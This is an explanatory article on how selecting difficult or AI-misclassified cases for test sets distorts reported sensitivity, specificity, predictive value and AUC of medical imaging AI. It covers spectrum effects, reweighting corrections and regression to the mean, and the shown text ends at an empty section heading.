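# Hand-Picked Difficult Cases in Medical AI Evaluation: How They Distort Reported Accuracy, and What Limits the Bias

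## What is a test set, and how do hand-picked difficult cases get into it?

Medical AI systems that read images classify them, for example as cancer or no cancer, and developers report how often the classification is right. Much of this work concerns pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue. A laboratory cuts a thin slice of tissue, stains it and mounts it on a glass slide. A scanner turns the slide into a digital image, and the AI marks suspicious regions or gives the whole slide a score. Some slides are easy for any pathologist to diagnose, while experts disagree about others, so the reported accuracy depends on both the software and the choice of test slides.

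### Training, tuning and test sets

Developers divide their cases into a training set, a tuning set and a test set. The AI learns from the training set, as a program adjusts the system's internal numbers until its outputs fit the known diagnoses. Developers use the tuning set to compare versions of the system and choose its settings, such as how suspicious a slide must look before the AI flags it. They use the test set only to measure the finished system. It has to represent the intended-use population, meaning all the cases the AI would encounter in practice. Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology*, advise using a test set only once and keeping it out of development. If developers adjust a system to particular cases, its score on those cases is no longer a realistic estimate of its score on new ones.

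The word "validation" has different meanings in machine learning and medicine. Machine-learning researchers use a validation set to tune a model, but in medicine validation usually means checking a finished test on patients, which machine-learning researchers call testing. Walston, Seki and colleagues (2024), in *Data Set Terminology of Deep Learning in Medicine*, trace the confusion through well-known papers. A 2016 article on an AI for diabetic eye disease used "tuning set" and "validation set", and a group that later reproduced the work called the same two sets "validation set" and "test set". A reader who assumes the wrong meaning may mistake a score on the tuning cases for a score on new ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, avoids using "validation" for tuning and uses "tuning data" and "test data" in its *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence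 Glossary*.

### The figures that come out of a test

A set of 150 prostate biopsy slides from *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* is small enough to show where the usual figures come from. Two expert pathologists settled the diagnosis of each slide. Their verdict was the reference standard, the diagnosis that researchers take as correct when they score the AI. (In other studies a laboratory test or a biopsy result does this job.)

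| | Cancer | Benign (no cancer) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI positive | 109 | 3 | 112 |
| AI negative | 0 | 38 | 38 |
| Total | 109 | 41 | 150 |

- Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the test calls positive: 109 of 109, or 100%.
- Specificity is the share of disease-free cases that the test calls negative: 38 of 41, or 92.7%.
- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the test gets right: 147 of 150, or 98.0%.
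- Positive predictive value is the share of positive calls that are correct: 109 of 112, or 97.3%. Negative predictive value is the same thing for negative calls: 38 of 38, or 100%.
- Prevalence is the share of all cases that have the disease: 109 of 150, or 72.7%.

A working laboratory may see far fewer cancers than that. Taniyama, Kuraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Development of an artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection system for routine gastric biopsy*, put the share of malignant samples among stomach biopsies at about 10 to 50% in several Japanese hospitals. Suppose the prostate AI kept its sensitivity and specificity in a laboratory with 10% prevalence. Among 1,000 slides, it would flag all 100 cancers and about 66 of the 900 benign slides, so its positive predictive value would be about 60% instead of 97.3%. Prevalence does not shift sensitivity and specificity in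 this way, because each is calculated from only one column of the table, but each is lower when the slides in its column are harder.

Most systems give each slide a score, and the developer sets a threshold above which a slide counts as positive. With the stomach system of Taniyama and colleagues, a threshold of 0.899 gave 96.9% sensitivity and 80.4% specificity when a pathologist viewed the marked regions at low magnification. Raising the threshold to 0.977 cut sensitivity to 87.8% and increased specificity to 100%. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen disease-free case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Although AUC doesn't depend on any one threshold,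 it varies with the cases in the test set.

### From prototype to picked slide

The feedback loop begins when developers show a prototype to pathologists. Taniyama and colleagues made trial images at several candidate thresholds and chose the final values based on the judgement of the group's most experienced pathologist, who had looked through the images. The same pathologist later judged the system's performance on 190 samples. Asking an expert is not improper, but the people who know best where a prototype fails can then influence which slides it is tested on next.

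The pathologists then name the pitfalls, and published reviews of AI errors suggest what these are likely to be. One is very small tumours. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry*, the AI missed cancer on nine slides from one site, and the median length of cancer on those slides was 1 mm. Another is benign tissue that looks like cancer. Most false alarms in *An international multi-institutional validation study of the algorithm for prostate cancer detection* fell on known mimics of cancer or on dense inflammation. The other usual pitfall is poor slide quality. In the same validation study, bad cutting and staining were the only feature that at least some of the missed tumours shared, and *Detection of basal cell carcinoma on whole-slide images from Mohs micrographic surgery* adds folded tissue and blur.

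The list is incomplete, however. In one of the skin-cancer collections, the AI missed 22 tumours. Six were tiny, but the experts who reviewed the other 16 could see them clearly. A pathologist asked to guess the system's weak points would be unlikely to suggest clear tumours like these.

Finally, someone searches the archive for slides of the named kinds. For a 100-case set in *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists*, one expert pathologist chose 20 benign biopsies to cover the full range of features that can be mistaken for cancer, including shrunken glands and cells altered by inflammation. Other researchers select cases based on the AI's earlier results. In *Next-generation lung cancer pathology*, the researchers built two "challenging" sets mostly from cases that the AI had misclassified or scored as borderline.

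### Four places a difficult slide can go

Researchers can put a difficult slide in the test set or the training set, move it from one to the other, or exclude it from the study as unsuitable. These choices shift the reported figures in different directions.

Adding difficult slides to the test set usually lowers the measured accuracy. Tiny tumours reduce sensitivity, and benign look-alikes reduce specificity. For instance, specificity on the look-alikes in the 20 hand-picked prostate biopsies is probably lower than it would be on ordinary benign biopsies. Accuracy may not drop, though, because slides that are difficult for pathologists may be easy for the AI. In studies that measure how much the AI helps doctors, difficult cases can even improve the result. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance document on AI that marks abnormalities in radiology images, warns that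 such cases can exaggerate the benefit if the AI helps most on them.

Adding the same slides to the training set tends to raise the reported figures, at least for that kind of case, and the improvement can be real. *Generalizability of a biopsy-trained artificial intelligence algorithm to TURP and HoLEP specimens* reports two missed cancers, both small and inconspicuous, and suggests that the reason was training material rich in more obvious tumours. The natural remedy would be to train on more small tumours, and a separate test set can show whether that worked. But if the test slides come from the same list of pitfalls as the new training slides, the score mostly reflects how well the AI handles those pitfalls.

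Moving a slide that the AI gets wrong from the test set to the training set raises the score even if the AI learns nothing from it. The prostate AI wrongly flagged three benign slides, so its specificity was 38 of 41. If the developer moved those three slides into the training set and scored the unchanged AI on the rest, specificity would rise to 38 of 38, or 100%. Leaving a copy of a moved slide in the test set also inflates the score, because the AI has then trained on a test case. This overlap can happen by accident. Software cuts the huge slide images into small tiles, and Homeyer and colleagues warn that a random split can put tiles from one slide into both sets. Moving a slide from training to test tends to lower the score if the developer retrains the AI from scratch without that slide, and to raise it if nobody retrains the AI.

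Leaving out difficult cases also raises the reported figures, and it is easy to overlook. *AI for pathologists* describes a test on 172 "consecutive" lymph-node slides, but the researchers had left out slides with artifacts, dead tissue or poor staining and all cases with equivocal diagnoses. Taniyama and colleagues reported sensitivity and specificity for 190 stomach samples, of which 92 were benign and 98 were definite cancers. They had used benign tumours and suspicious samples in setting the thresholds, but did not include them in those results.

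It is right to exclude some images, such as a slide so blurred that a laboratory would rescan it before using any AI on it. Homeyer and colleagues call the boundary between suitable and unsuitable images fuzzy. They want developers to define it before collecting the slides, and to keep artifacts and odd-looking tissue if they would appear when the product is in use. The AI's undecided results raise a similar problem. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, recommend counting these as errors instead of dropping them. They cite a pooled analysis of heart-artery scans in which this strict rule gave an AUC of 0.93, while more lenient rules gave 0.96 to 0.99.

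### Good reasons for picking

The most obvious reason to hand-pick cases is that a disease is rare. A study that takes patients as they come may need an impractical number of them, so the FDA accepts test sets with extra diseased cases and, within limits, extra challenging ones. In *Rethinking Machine Learning Model Evaluation in Pathology*, Javed, Juyal and colleagues (2022), of the pathology AI company PathAI, add that disease is a continuous process and that a test set with everyday proportions may include too few borderline cases. They recommend adding some, but warn that doing so introduces selection bias.

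A stronger reason to hand-pick difficult cases is hidden stratification, where a model does well on average but poorly on a subgroup. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues re-examined an AI that finds hip fractures on X-rays. Its sensitivity was 0.981 across 643 fractures but 0.900 on the 38 subtle ones. Because there were so few subtle fractures, the 95% confidence interval around the lower figure runs from roughly 0.76 to 0.96. A hospital would have to collect about 3,400 fractures to get 200 subtle fractures at the same rate, so searching the archive for subtle ones is much quicker.

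In their second, more alarming example, an AI for chest X-rays detected pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, with an AUC of 0.87. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The team then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether it had a drain. The AUC was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one. Because 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients already being treated, although the untreated patients are the ones in danger.

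The feedback loop worked well here because an expert spotted a pitfall and the researchers responded by reporting two figures for the existing test set, rather than adding hard cases to a single total. Expert review of this kind is still useful because hospital records often lack the labels that would reveal a weak subgroup. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures do not always match the recorded categories, and *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes image properties that lower performance and do not appear in any clinical log.

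### An older habit, and the names for it

Pathologists were enriching test sets with difficult cases before modern AI arrived. In *Validation of diagnostic accuracy using digital slides in routine histopathology*, Fónyad, Krenács and colleagues (2012) tested whether doctors could diagnose as well from scanned slides as through a microscope. Eight pathologists in Budapest re-read 306 archived cases on screen, with no AI involved. The researchers call the cases "randomly selected" in the abstract. According to the methods section, they randomised the selection but also removed simple cases, such as appendicitis, to raise the share of challenging ones.

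The on-screen diagnosis fully agreed with the later consensus in 88.2% of cases. Agreement was probably higher in everyday work, which includes appendix specimens, but Fónyad and colleagues didn't report how many cases they removed, so the difference can't be calculated. They also described their results as in line with earlier studies that had reported 94 to 98% accuracy, but that comparison is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult each study's cases were. The comparison within their own set is sounder because both methods were used on the same cases. The microscope diagnosis was correct in 36 of the disputed cases and the on-screen diagnosis in 27.

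They enriched the test set, which means they deliberately included more cases of one kind than practice contains. The FDA calls a study a stress test if its designers enrich it with unusually hard cases that still fall within the intended use. Enrichment is a design choice, but it leads to selection bias, a systematic error from an unrepresentative sample, when someone reads the result as the rate to expect in practice. Spectrum bias is selection bias in which part of the range of cases is missing, as the easy cases were in Budapest. Pavlou and colleagues mention a proposal to call this a "spectrum effect" instead, because the figure remains valid for the narrower group of patients. The 88.2% figure may indeed be a fair estimate for challenging cases.

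In consecutive sampling, researchers take every eligible case in order of arrival, so they don't choose among them. *Augmenting the Pathology Lab* (2019) describes a test of a skin-biopsy AI on 13,537 uncurated slides, taken in the order three laboratories had registered them. Such a set matches the everyday mix of cases at those laboratories, and it contains rare pitfalls only as often as they occurred there.

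## How does the share of difficult cases change sensitivity and specificity?

Difficult slides lower an AI's measured accuracy more when they make up a larger share of the set or when the gap between its performance on ordinary and difficult slides is wider.

### A weighted average

Divide the cancers in a test set into ordinary and difficult ones. Because sensitivity is a share of all the cancers, the figure for the whole set is an average of the figures for the two groups, weighted by their shares:

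sensitivity = (share of ordinary cancers × sensitivity on ordinary cancers) + (share of difficult cancers × sensitivity on difficult cancers)

Specificity is likewise a weighted average over the disease-free slides, which are divided into ordinary benign slides and look-alikes. Either average can include more kinds of slide. *Spectrum bias*, a paper on how doctors should apply diagnostic studies, notes that published figures are usually weighted averages across broad populations, while a doctor needs the figure for the patient's subgroup.

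Suppose an AI detects 98% of ordinary cancers and 80% of difficult ones, and correctly clears 97% of ordinary benign slides and 75% of look-alikes, which are benign slides that resemble cancer. If 10% of the cancers in a laboratory's routine work are difficult and 5% of the benign slides are look-alikes, sensitivity is 0.90 × 98% + 0.10 × 80% = 96.2%, and specificity is 0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 75% = 95.9%. A developer who builds a test set from a pathologist's list of pitfalls might end up with one in which 50% of the cancers are difficult and 30% of the benign slides are look-alikes.

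| Test set | Difficult cancers | Look-alikes | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult cases removed | 0% | 0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Routine | 10% | 5% | 96.2% | 95.9% |
| Hand-picked | 50% | 30% | 89.0% | 90.4% |

The AI is the same in all three rows. Every extra 10 percentage points of difficult cancers lowers its sensitivity by 1.8 points, and every extra 10 points of look-alikes lowers its specificity by 2.2 points. The change looks bigger as a miss rate, which almost triples from 3.8% of cancers in routine work to 11.0% in the hand-picked set. If the AI detected difficult cancers as well as it detects the others, picking difficult ones would not change its sensitivity.

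Removing the difficult cases has a smaller effect in this example because routine work contains few of them. Researchers can exclude such cases unintentionally. The textbook chapter *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that studies which recruit sick and healthy people separately often include people whose disease status is clearer than in practice. In *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, researchers deliberately deleted 241 samples with intermediate antibody levels to demonstrate the effect.

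### Predictive value can rise while the AI looks worse

Suppose the laboratory reads 10,000 slides and 20% of them show cancer. The AI finds 1,924 of the 2,000 cancers and wrongly flags 328 of the 8,000 benign slides, so its positive predictive value, the share of its positive calls that are correct, is 85%. Now suppose the hand-picked set has 1,000 cancers and 1,000 benign slides. The AI finds 890 of the cancers and wrongly flags 96 of the benign slides, so its positive predictive value rises to 90% even though its sensitivity and specificity both fall.

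Positive predictive value is higher in the hand-picked set because it has one benign slide for every cancer, whereas the laboratory has four, so there are far fewer opportunities for false alarms. Negative predictive value falls from 99% in the laboratory to 89% in the hand-picked set. Pavlou and colleagues point out that nobody can measure predictive values directly in a study where the investigator sets the ratio of diseased to disease-free cases.

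A common remedy is to recalculate the predictive value from the study's sensitivity and specificity, using the prevalence in practice. With the figures from the hand-picked slides and 20% prevalence, that gives 70%, which is further from the true 85% than the uncorrected 90%. The recalculation corrects for prevalence but not for the excess of difficult slides.

*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives a hypothetical example of the opposite error. A family doctor reads about a test for bacterial infection that had 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity in a study comparing infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from an orthopaedic clinic. If 10% of the doctor's own patients with symptoms of infection have a bacterial infection, a positive result appears to mean a 78% chance of infection.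 A second study, in the general population, found 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity, and with those figures the chance is 50%.

Accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by prevalence. The AI's accuracy is 96.0% in the laboratory and 89.7% in the hand-picked set. Almost all of this drop comes from the larger share of difficult slides, because the AI's sensitivity and specificity are so close that prevalence hardly affects accuracy. Difficult slides make up 6% of the laboratory's slides and account for about 35% of the AI's errors there, while in the hand-picked set they make up 40% of the slides and account for 85% of the errors.

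### The ROC curve and the threshold

The same averaging applies at every threshold, so adding difficult cases among both positive and negative cases shifts the whole ROC curve. At the threshold used so far, the false-alarm rate rises from 4.1% to 9.6% and sensitivity falls from 96.2% to 89.0%, which moves that threshold's point on the curve down and to the right.

Prevalence does not affect the area under the curve (AUC), because the AUC is based on pairs of one diseased case and one disease-free case. Adding more cancers of the usual kind therefore leaves the AUC unchanged, apart from chance. Adding difficult cases changes the mix of pairs. A difficult cancer is paired with a look-alike in 0.5% of pairs in routine work (10% × 5%) and in 15% of pairs in the hand-picked set. This example assumes that the scores in each of the four groups follow bell curves of equal width, positioned to match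 the percentages above. The AI then ranks an ordinary cancer above an ordinary benign slide 99.7% of the time, but a difficult cancer above a look-alike only 86% of the time. The resulting AUC is 0.993 for the routine mix and 0.964 for the hand-picked one.

*International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues, 2020) reported two AUCs for the same AI. On mammograms from 3,097 American women, weighted to resemble ordinary screening, the AUC was 0.811 (95% confidence interval 0.791 to 0.831). The researchers also drew a smaller sample from these women to compare the AI with six radiologists, and chose its proportions partly to make the task harder. In about a third of the cancer-free cases analysed, something had looked suspicious enough for the woman to have a biopsy, which found no cancer. On this sample the AUC was 0.740 (0.696 to 0.794).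 The two confidence intervals barely overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

Difficult cases can also lead a developer to choose the wrong threshold. Suppose the developer of the invented AI wants 96.2% sensitivity and lowers the threshold until the AI reaches it on a tuning set with the hand-picked mix. With the same bell curves, sensitivity in routine work would be 98.9%, but specificity would fall from 95.9% to 87.8%, and the laboratory would get three times as many false alarms as it needed to.

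*Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (Schurz, Solander and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in three commercial systems tested on Swedish screening data. All three performed worst on the densest breasts. The researchers set each system's threshold to match the radiologists' cancer detection rate, using data only from women with dense breasts, and then applied it to the whole screening population. The systems detected 8 to 16% more cancers than with a properly set threshold, and their false-positive rates were 44 to 80% higher.

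### Spectrum bias or spectrum effect?

Doctors faced this problem long before AI read images. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) asked why so many tests had looked promising at first but later proved worthless. They blamed studies that included too narrow a range of sick and healthy people, and studies that did not keep the reading of the test independent of the final diagnosis. Both faults can make a test look better than it is. Their concern was therefore samples that were too easy, as in the top row of the table, whereas a collection of pitfalls is usually too hard.

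Usher-Smith and colleagues explain that difficult cases arise because many diseases lie on a continuum and doctors diagnose them using a cutoff, such as a fasting blood glucose of 7.0 mmol/L for diabetes. Every test has some error, so a person just above the cutoff may well test negative, while a person far above it will test positive. Sensitivity and specificity therefore depend on how many people are close to the cutoff. In one of their simulations, 20% of people had the disease and a single bell curve described the whole population. Sensitivity was 85% and specificity was 95%. With the same prevalence but two well-separated peaks, one for healthy people and one for sick people, sensitivity was 98% and specificity was 99%. Studies that take their patients from a hospital and their controls from the community can have a similar two-peaked distribution.

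These simulations also show an exception to the rule that prevalence does not affect sensitivity and specificity. The rule holds if the mix of easy and difficult cases within each group stays the same, but a laboratory that sees fewer cancers may also see a different mix of them. When the single bell curve shifted towards health, prevalence fell and a larger share of the remaining disease lay close to the line, so sensitivity fell and specificity rose.

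Ransohoff and Feinstein did not use the term "spectrum bias", which came later. In *Spectrum Bias or Spectrum Effect?*, Mulherin and Miller (2002) proposed replacing it with "spectrum effect". Usher-Smith and colleagues also prefer the newer term, because variation between groups of patients is inherent in testing and need not be anyone's mistake. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* gives a logical argument for this view. Sensitivity is usually defined as the proportion of people with a disease who test positive, but that definition is incomplete until someone specifies the population. On this reading, 89.0% and 96.2% are both correct sensitivities for the invented AI, each for its own population.

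Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, keep both terms but give them different meanings, following earlier work by Goehring and colleagues. A spectrum effect occurs when sensitivity or specificity differs between groups, and it becomes a spectrum bias if the likelihood ratios also differ. The positive likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate. Multiplying the odds of disease before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a positive result. If this ratio differs between groups, a doctor who uses the overall figure will misjudge a patient's chance of disease.

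They applied this to cervical smears from 1,781 women. Among women who came for screening, sensitivity was 70% and specificity 94%, with a likelihood ratio of 12.3. Among women whom doctors had referred after an abnormal smear, sensitivity was 93% and specificity 60%, and the ratio was only 2.3. Because the ratio changed, this difference is a bias in their sense. Age also changed sensitivity and specificity, but in routine readings it had no independent influence on the likelihood ratios, so in their terms it produced only an effect. The hand-picked slides produce a bias by the same test, because the invented AI's ratio is 23.5 in routine work and 9.3 in the hand-picked set.

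Part of the difference between the two groups of women came from how pathologists read the smears. When they reread them without knowing the clinical history, the groups' results moved closer together, with 75% sensitivity and 92% specificity for screening and 89% and 77% for referrals. Pathologists who know that a woman has had an abnormal smear may be more likely to call the next one positive. An AI that sees only the slide and keeps a fixed threshold doesn't make this adjustment, so a weighted average that assumes constant sensitivity and specificity within each group probably describes its accuracy better than a human reader's.

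These authors disagree mostly about terminology. They all want researchers to report separate figures for different patient groups, and Mulherin and Miller note that sample size is the main limit on doing so.

### Working back to the routine figure

Separate figures for ordinary and difficult cancers let a laboratory estimate sensitivity for its own mix of cases, whatever the mix in the test set. Suppose a paper reports 98% sensitivity on ordinary cancers and 80% on difficult ones. A laboratory should expect 94.4% sensitivity if 20% of its cancers are difficult, and 97.1% if only 5% are. Even a rough estimate of that share is useful, because the hand-picked figure of 89.0% is well below both results.

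Overall sensitivity on the hand-picked set is not enough to work out an AI's sensitivity in routine work, even when half the cancers in the set are known to be difficult. An AI that found 90% of ordinary cancers and 88% of difficult ones would also score 89.0% on the set, but its sensitivity in routine work would be 89.8%, compared with 96.2% for the other system.

Enrichment reduces precision little if the developer reports the groups separately. The standard error of the overall sensitivity is about 1.9 percentage points both with 100 cancers taken at random from routine work and with 50 ordinary and 50 difficult cancers reweighted to the routine shares. But the standard error for difficult cancers drops from about 13 points to 6, because the enriched sample has 50 of them instead of roughly 10.

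All this assumes that the difficult slides in the test set are typical of difficult slides in practice. Suppose the pathologist remembered the worst ones, and the AI found only 70% of them. The reweighted sensitivity would be 95.2%, only one point too low, because difficult cancers have a weight of just 0.10. An unrepresentative choice of ordinary cancers matters more because their weight is 0.90. If the developer chose textbook examples as the ordinary cancers and the AI found all of them, the estimate would be 1.8 points too high. The ordinary slides therefore need to be chosen at least as carefully as the difficult ones.

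### Weighting each case by its chance of selection

A more general method is inverse-probability weighting, which weights each case by one divided by its probability of being in the sample. Suppose the laboratory's 2,000 cancers include 200 difficult ones. A developer takes all 200, and a computer draws 200 of the 1,800 ordinary cancers at random. Each ordinary cancer had a one-in-nine chance of being drawn, so it counts nine times. Each difficult cancer was certain to be included, so it counts once. If the AI finds 196 of the sampled ordinary cancers and 160 of the difficult ones, the unweighted sensitivity is 356 out of 400, or 89.0%. The weighted sensitivity is 196 × 9 + 160 = 1,924 out of 2,000, or 96.2%, which matches the routine figure.

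McKinney and colleagues obtained their AUC of 0.811 by weighting their cases. A Chicago hospital had supplied the records of all women who had undergone a breast biopsy, but only 7,522 of the 143,238 who had been screened without a biopsy or a cancer diagnosis. Each of the 7,522 therefore represented about 19 women. The researchers had also favored mammograms taken shortly before a biopsy, to include more difficult cases. To correct for this, they simulated 100 random selections and compared the results with their own. The final weights were 23.61 for a case without a biopsy, 0.64 for a case with a negative biopsy and 1 for a cancer, so a case without a biopsy counted about 37 times as much as one with a negative biopsy. Because all cancers had the same weight, the correction affected specificity and the ROC curve but not sensitivity.

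Schurz and colleagues checked such a correction against data from every screening examination in three Swedish regions in 2017, which included 867 cancers and 40,022 cancer-free examinations. They applied it to a reduced set with the same number of cancers but only 4,334 randomly chosen cancer-free examinations. When they restored the true ratio by counting each cancer-free examination in the reduced set about nine times, the radiologists' accuracy figures were nearly the same as in the full data.

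The correction worked because the cancer-free women in the reduced set were chosen at random. When the researchers deliberately combined younger women with cancer and older women without it, the AUC of all three AI systems fell. Weights correct only for the characteristics used to calculate them, and correcting the ratio of cancers to non-cancers can't reverse this drop because AUC doesn't depend on that ratio.

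In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested an AI for diabetic eye disease and planned in advance how to correct for enrichment. Partway through the trial, they began to recruit people with poorly controlled blood sugar because they needed more participants with the disease. The statistician who triggered this step couldn't see the AI's results. Of the 621 participants without significant eye disease, 218 had entered through this enrichment. The AI's specificity was 89.5% among all 621, and 90.7% after a statistical model removed the influence of enrichment. The two figures imply that specificity was roughly 87% among the enriched participants.

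The researchers didn't correct sensitivity, although about half of the 198 participants with the disease also came from the enrichment. They explained that they had wanted more severe cases. The AI detected every case above a certain severity, so a sample with a more typical range of severity might have given a sensitivity below the reported 87.2%.

### Letting the computer choose

A developer can vary the known selection probabilities from case to case to learn as much as possible from each expert diagnosis. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) starts with a large pool of cases without diagnoses, of which the developer can label only a few. A second model estimates how likely the AI is to be wrong on each case. The computer then draws a case at random, with a higher probability for cases the AI is likely to get wrong, and an expert labels it. The process then repeats.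 The cases on which the AI is likely to fail are the most informative, but they are also harder than average. Kossen and colleagues showed that a plain average over cases chosen this way clearly overstates the AI's error rate.

Weights remove this bias. If the pool has N cases, the developer can label M of them, and the case drawn at step m had probability q at that step, its weight is:

weight = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1]

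If all remaining cases are equally likely to be drawn, every weight is 1 and the result is an ordinary average. Suppose the pool has 1,000 cases and the developer can label 100. If the first case drawn was twice as likely to be chosen as under an equal draw, its weight is 0.55. If it was half as likely, its weight is 1.90. Multiplying each case's error by its weight, adding the results and dividing by the number of labeled cases (M) gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate in the whole pool. The pool must still represent clinical practice, for instance by including every slide from a certain period.

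On standard collections of small, non-medical photographs, active testing matched the precision of random sampling with about a quarter of the labels on simpler tasks and about half on a harder one. When the researchers relied on the tested AI's own uncertainty to find its errors, instead of a second model, the estimates were less precise than with random sampling, presumably because the AI was confident about some of its mistakes. They also gave every case a minimum probability of being drawn, because an unexpected error could otherwise have an enormous weight on the rare occasions when it was drawn.

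### Why hand-picked slides have no weight

When a pathologist picks a difficult biopsy from the archive by memory, there is no selection probability to put into the formula, because another pathologist, or the same one a month later, might have picked a different slide. Pavlou and colleagues class this as non-probability sampling. A developer can still sort the slides into groups and weight each group by its share of routine cases, as above, but must then assume that the slides in each group are typical of it. That assumption fails completely if someone picked the slides because the AI had got them wrong, since the AI's score on them is then necessarily zero.

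Other slides, such as those with clearly visible skin tumours that one AI missed, have little or no chance of selection. If the set contains none of them, weighting cannot correct for their absence. If every slide had a minimum probability of selection, some of them would eventually be included.

The pathologist's knowledge can still guide the search for slides if the final choice is random. Someone can list every slide in the archive that matches a named pitfall, such as tumours shorter than 1 mm, and have a computer draw randomly from that list and from a second list of the remaining slides. Each slide's probability of being selected is then the number of slides drawn from its list divided by the total number on that list.

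## What happens when cases are picked because the AI or the experts got them wrong?

A developer can make a test set harder than routine work by filling it with tumours shorter than 1 mm. Two systems can still be compared fairly on that set, because the cases were chosen by tumour length and not by any AI's mistakes. If the developer instead collects the slides that one AI got wrong, that AI is certain to score zero on them. The FDA treats the two methods differently, accepting extra small polyps in a test of software for colon scans but advising against extra cases chosen by the software's own performance.

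### Two equally good models

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 slides with known diagnoses, and model A gets 900 of them right. The developer retrains it, and the new version, model B, also gets 900 right. B fails on 50 of the 100 slides that A got wrong and on 50 that A got right.

| Slides in the test | Number | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All slides | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| Slides that A got wrong | 100 | 0% | 50% |
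| Slides that A got right | 900 | 100% | 94.4% |
| Slides that B got wrong | 100 | 50% | 0% |

A developer who uses A's failures as the test set sees the score rise from 0% for A to 50% for B and may well announce a large gain. The test misses B's 50 new errors, which are all among the other 900 slides. If B's failures were the test set instead, A would look better by the same margin.

This is regression to the mean. When someone selects cases for an extreme result on one measurement, a second measurement of the same cases usually falls closer to the average. Doctors know the effect from blood pressure: patients with one very high reading tend to have a lower one next time, even without treatment. Here the first measurement is A's answer and the second is B's. How far the score recovers depends on how many errors the two models share:

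B's score on A's failures = 1 − (errors that A and B share ÷ all of A's errors)

Suppose models A and B each classify 900 of 1,000 slides correctly, and B is then tested only on the 100 slides A got wrong. If B repeats all of A's errors, it scores 0%. If the two models' errors are unrelated, B gets about 10 of those slides wrong, the same 10% error rate it has overall, and scores about 90%. An update that lowers overall accuracy can also look like an improvement on this test. If B gets only 850 of the 1,000 slides right and shares 60 errors with A, it is five points worse than A overall but still scores 40% on A's failures.

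Mixing in other slides reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. If the developer adds 100 randomly chosen slides from the 900 that A got right, A scores 50% on the combined set and the original B scores about 72%.

The effect can occur even with a single model. A language model can answer the same question differently on each attempt, and two scans of one slide can give slightly different scores, which can change the result when the score is close to the threshold. An unchanged AI retested on the cases it got wrong will therefore often get some of them right.

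Developers can still learn from the errors. If many of A's failures show crushed tissue, developers can search for new slides with crushed tissue, without checking A's output on them. A will probably do somewhat better on these slides than its original errors suggested, because part of the pattern may have been due to chance.

### Slides that experts disagree about

The same thing happens to doctors when their own mistakes determine the test set. Suppose two pathologists are each right on 900 of the 1,000 slides and share half their errors, so they disagree on 100 slides. If there are only two possible diagnoses, exactly one of them is right on each disputed slide, and their average score on these slides is 50%, however skilled they are. An AI that is also right on 90% of all slides, but whose errors are unrelated to theirs, will get about 90 of the 100 disputed slides right and look far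 better than two people who are just as accurate. A reader study that uses disputed slides can therefore be biased in the AI's favor.

Choosing cases the AI got wrong biases the comparison against the AI. The two "challenging" sets in *Next-generation lung cancer pathology* (2024) are an example. The study's AI classifies lung cancers as adenocarcinoma or squamous cell carcinoma from slides with the standard stain. Its accuracy was 92.9 to 97.8% on six collections of surgical specimens, and 94.1% and 95.5% on two collections of biopsies. About two-thirds of the cases in the challenging sets, one of surgical specimens and one of biopsies, were AI errors and borderline calls.

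Five pathologists who regularly work with lung cancer classified these cases from the same standard slides. The correct answers came from immunohistochemistry, an additional stain that uses antibodies to show which proteins the cells contain. The pathologists agreed with those answers in 37 to 73% of the surgical cases and 42 to 75% of the biopsies. Guessing between two types would give about 50% agreement.

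These figures are not comparable with the AI's 92.9 to 97.8% because they come from different slides. On the challenging sets, the way the researchers selected slides mostly determined the AI's score. They used these sets to argue that nobody can reliably classify such cases without the additional stain. The pathologists' low scores and frequent disagreements support that argument and suggest that many of the same slides are difficult for both the AI and the experts. The argument would be stronger if the same five pathologists had also read a random sample of slides, which would show how much of the drop in their accuracy came from the selection.

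The researchers could have picked cases by a fixed feature. Virtually all of the AI's errors were on poorly differentiated solid tumours, which lack the structures that distinguish the two types. A set of such tumours, including those the AI had classified correctly, would have tested the AI and the pathologists on equal terms. How the cases were picked also matters to other developers, because the researchers have released both challenging sets for academic use. A new model that does better on them than the original AI may be no better overall, as with model B on A's failures.

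### Wrong labels among the errors

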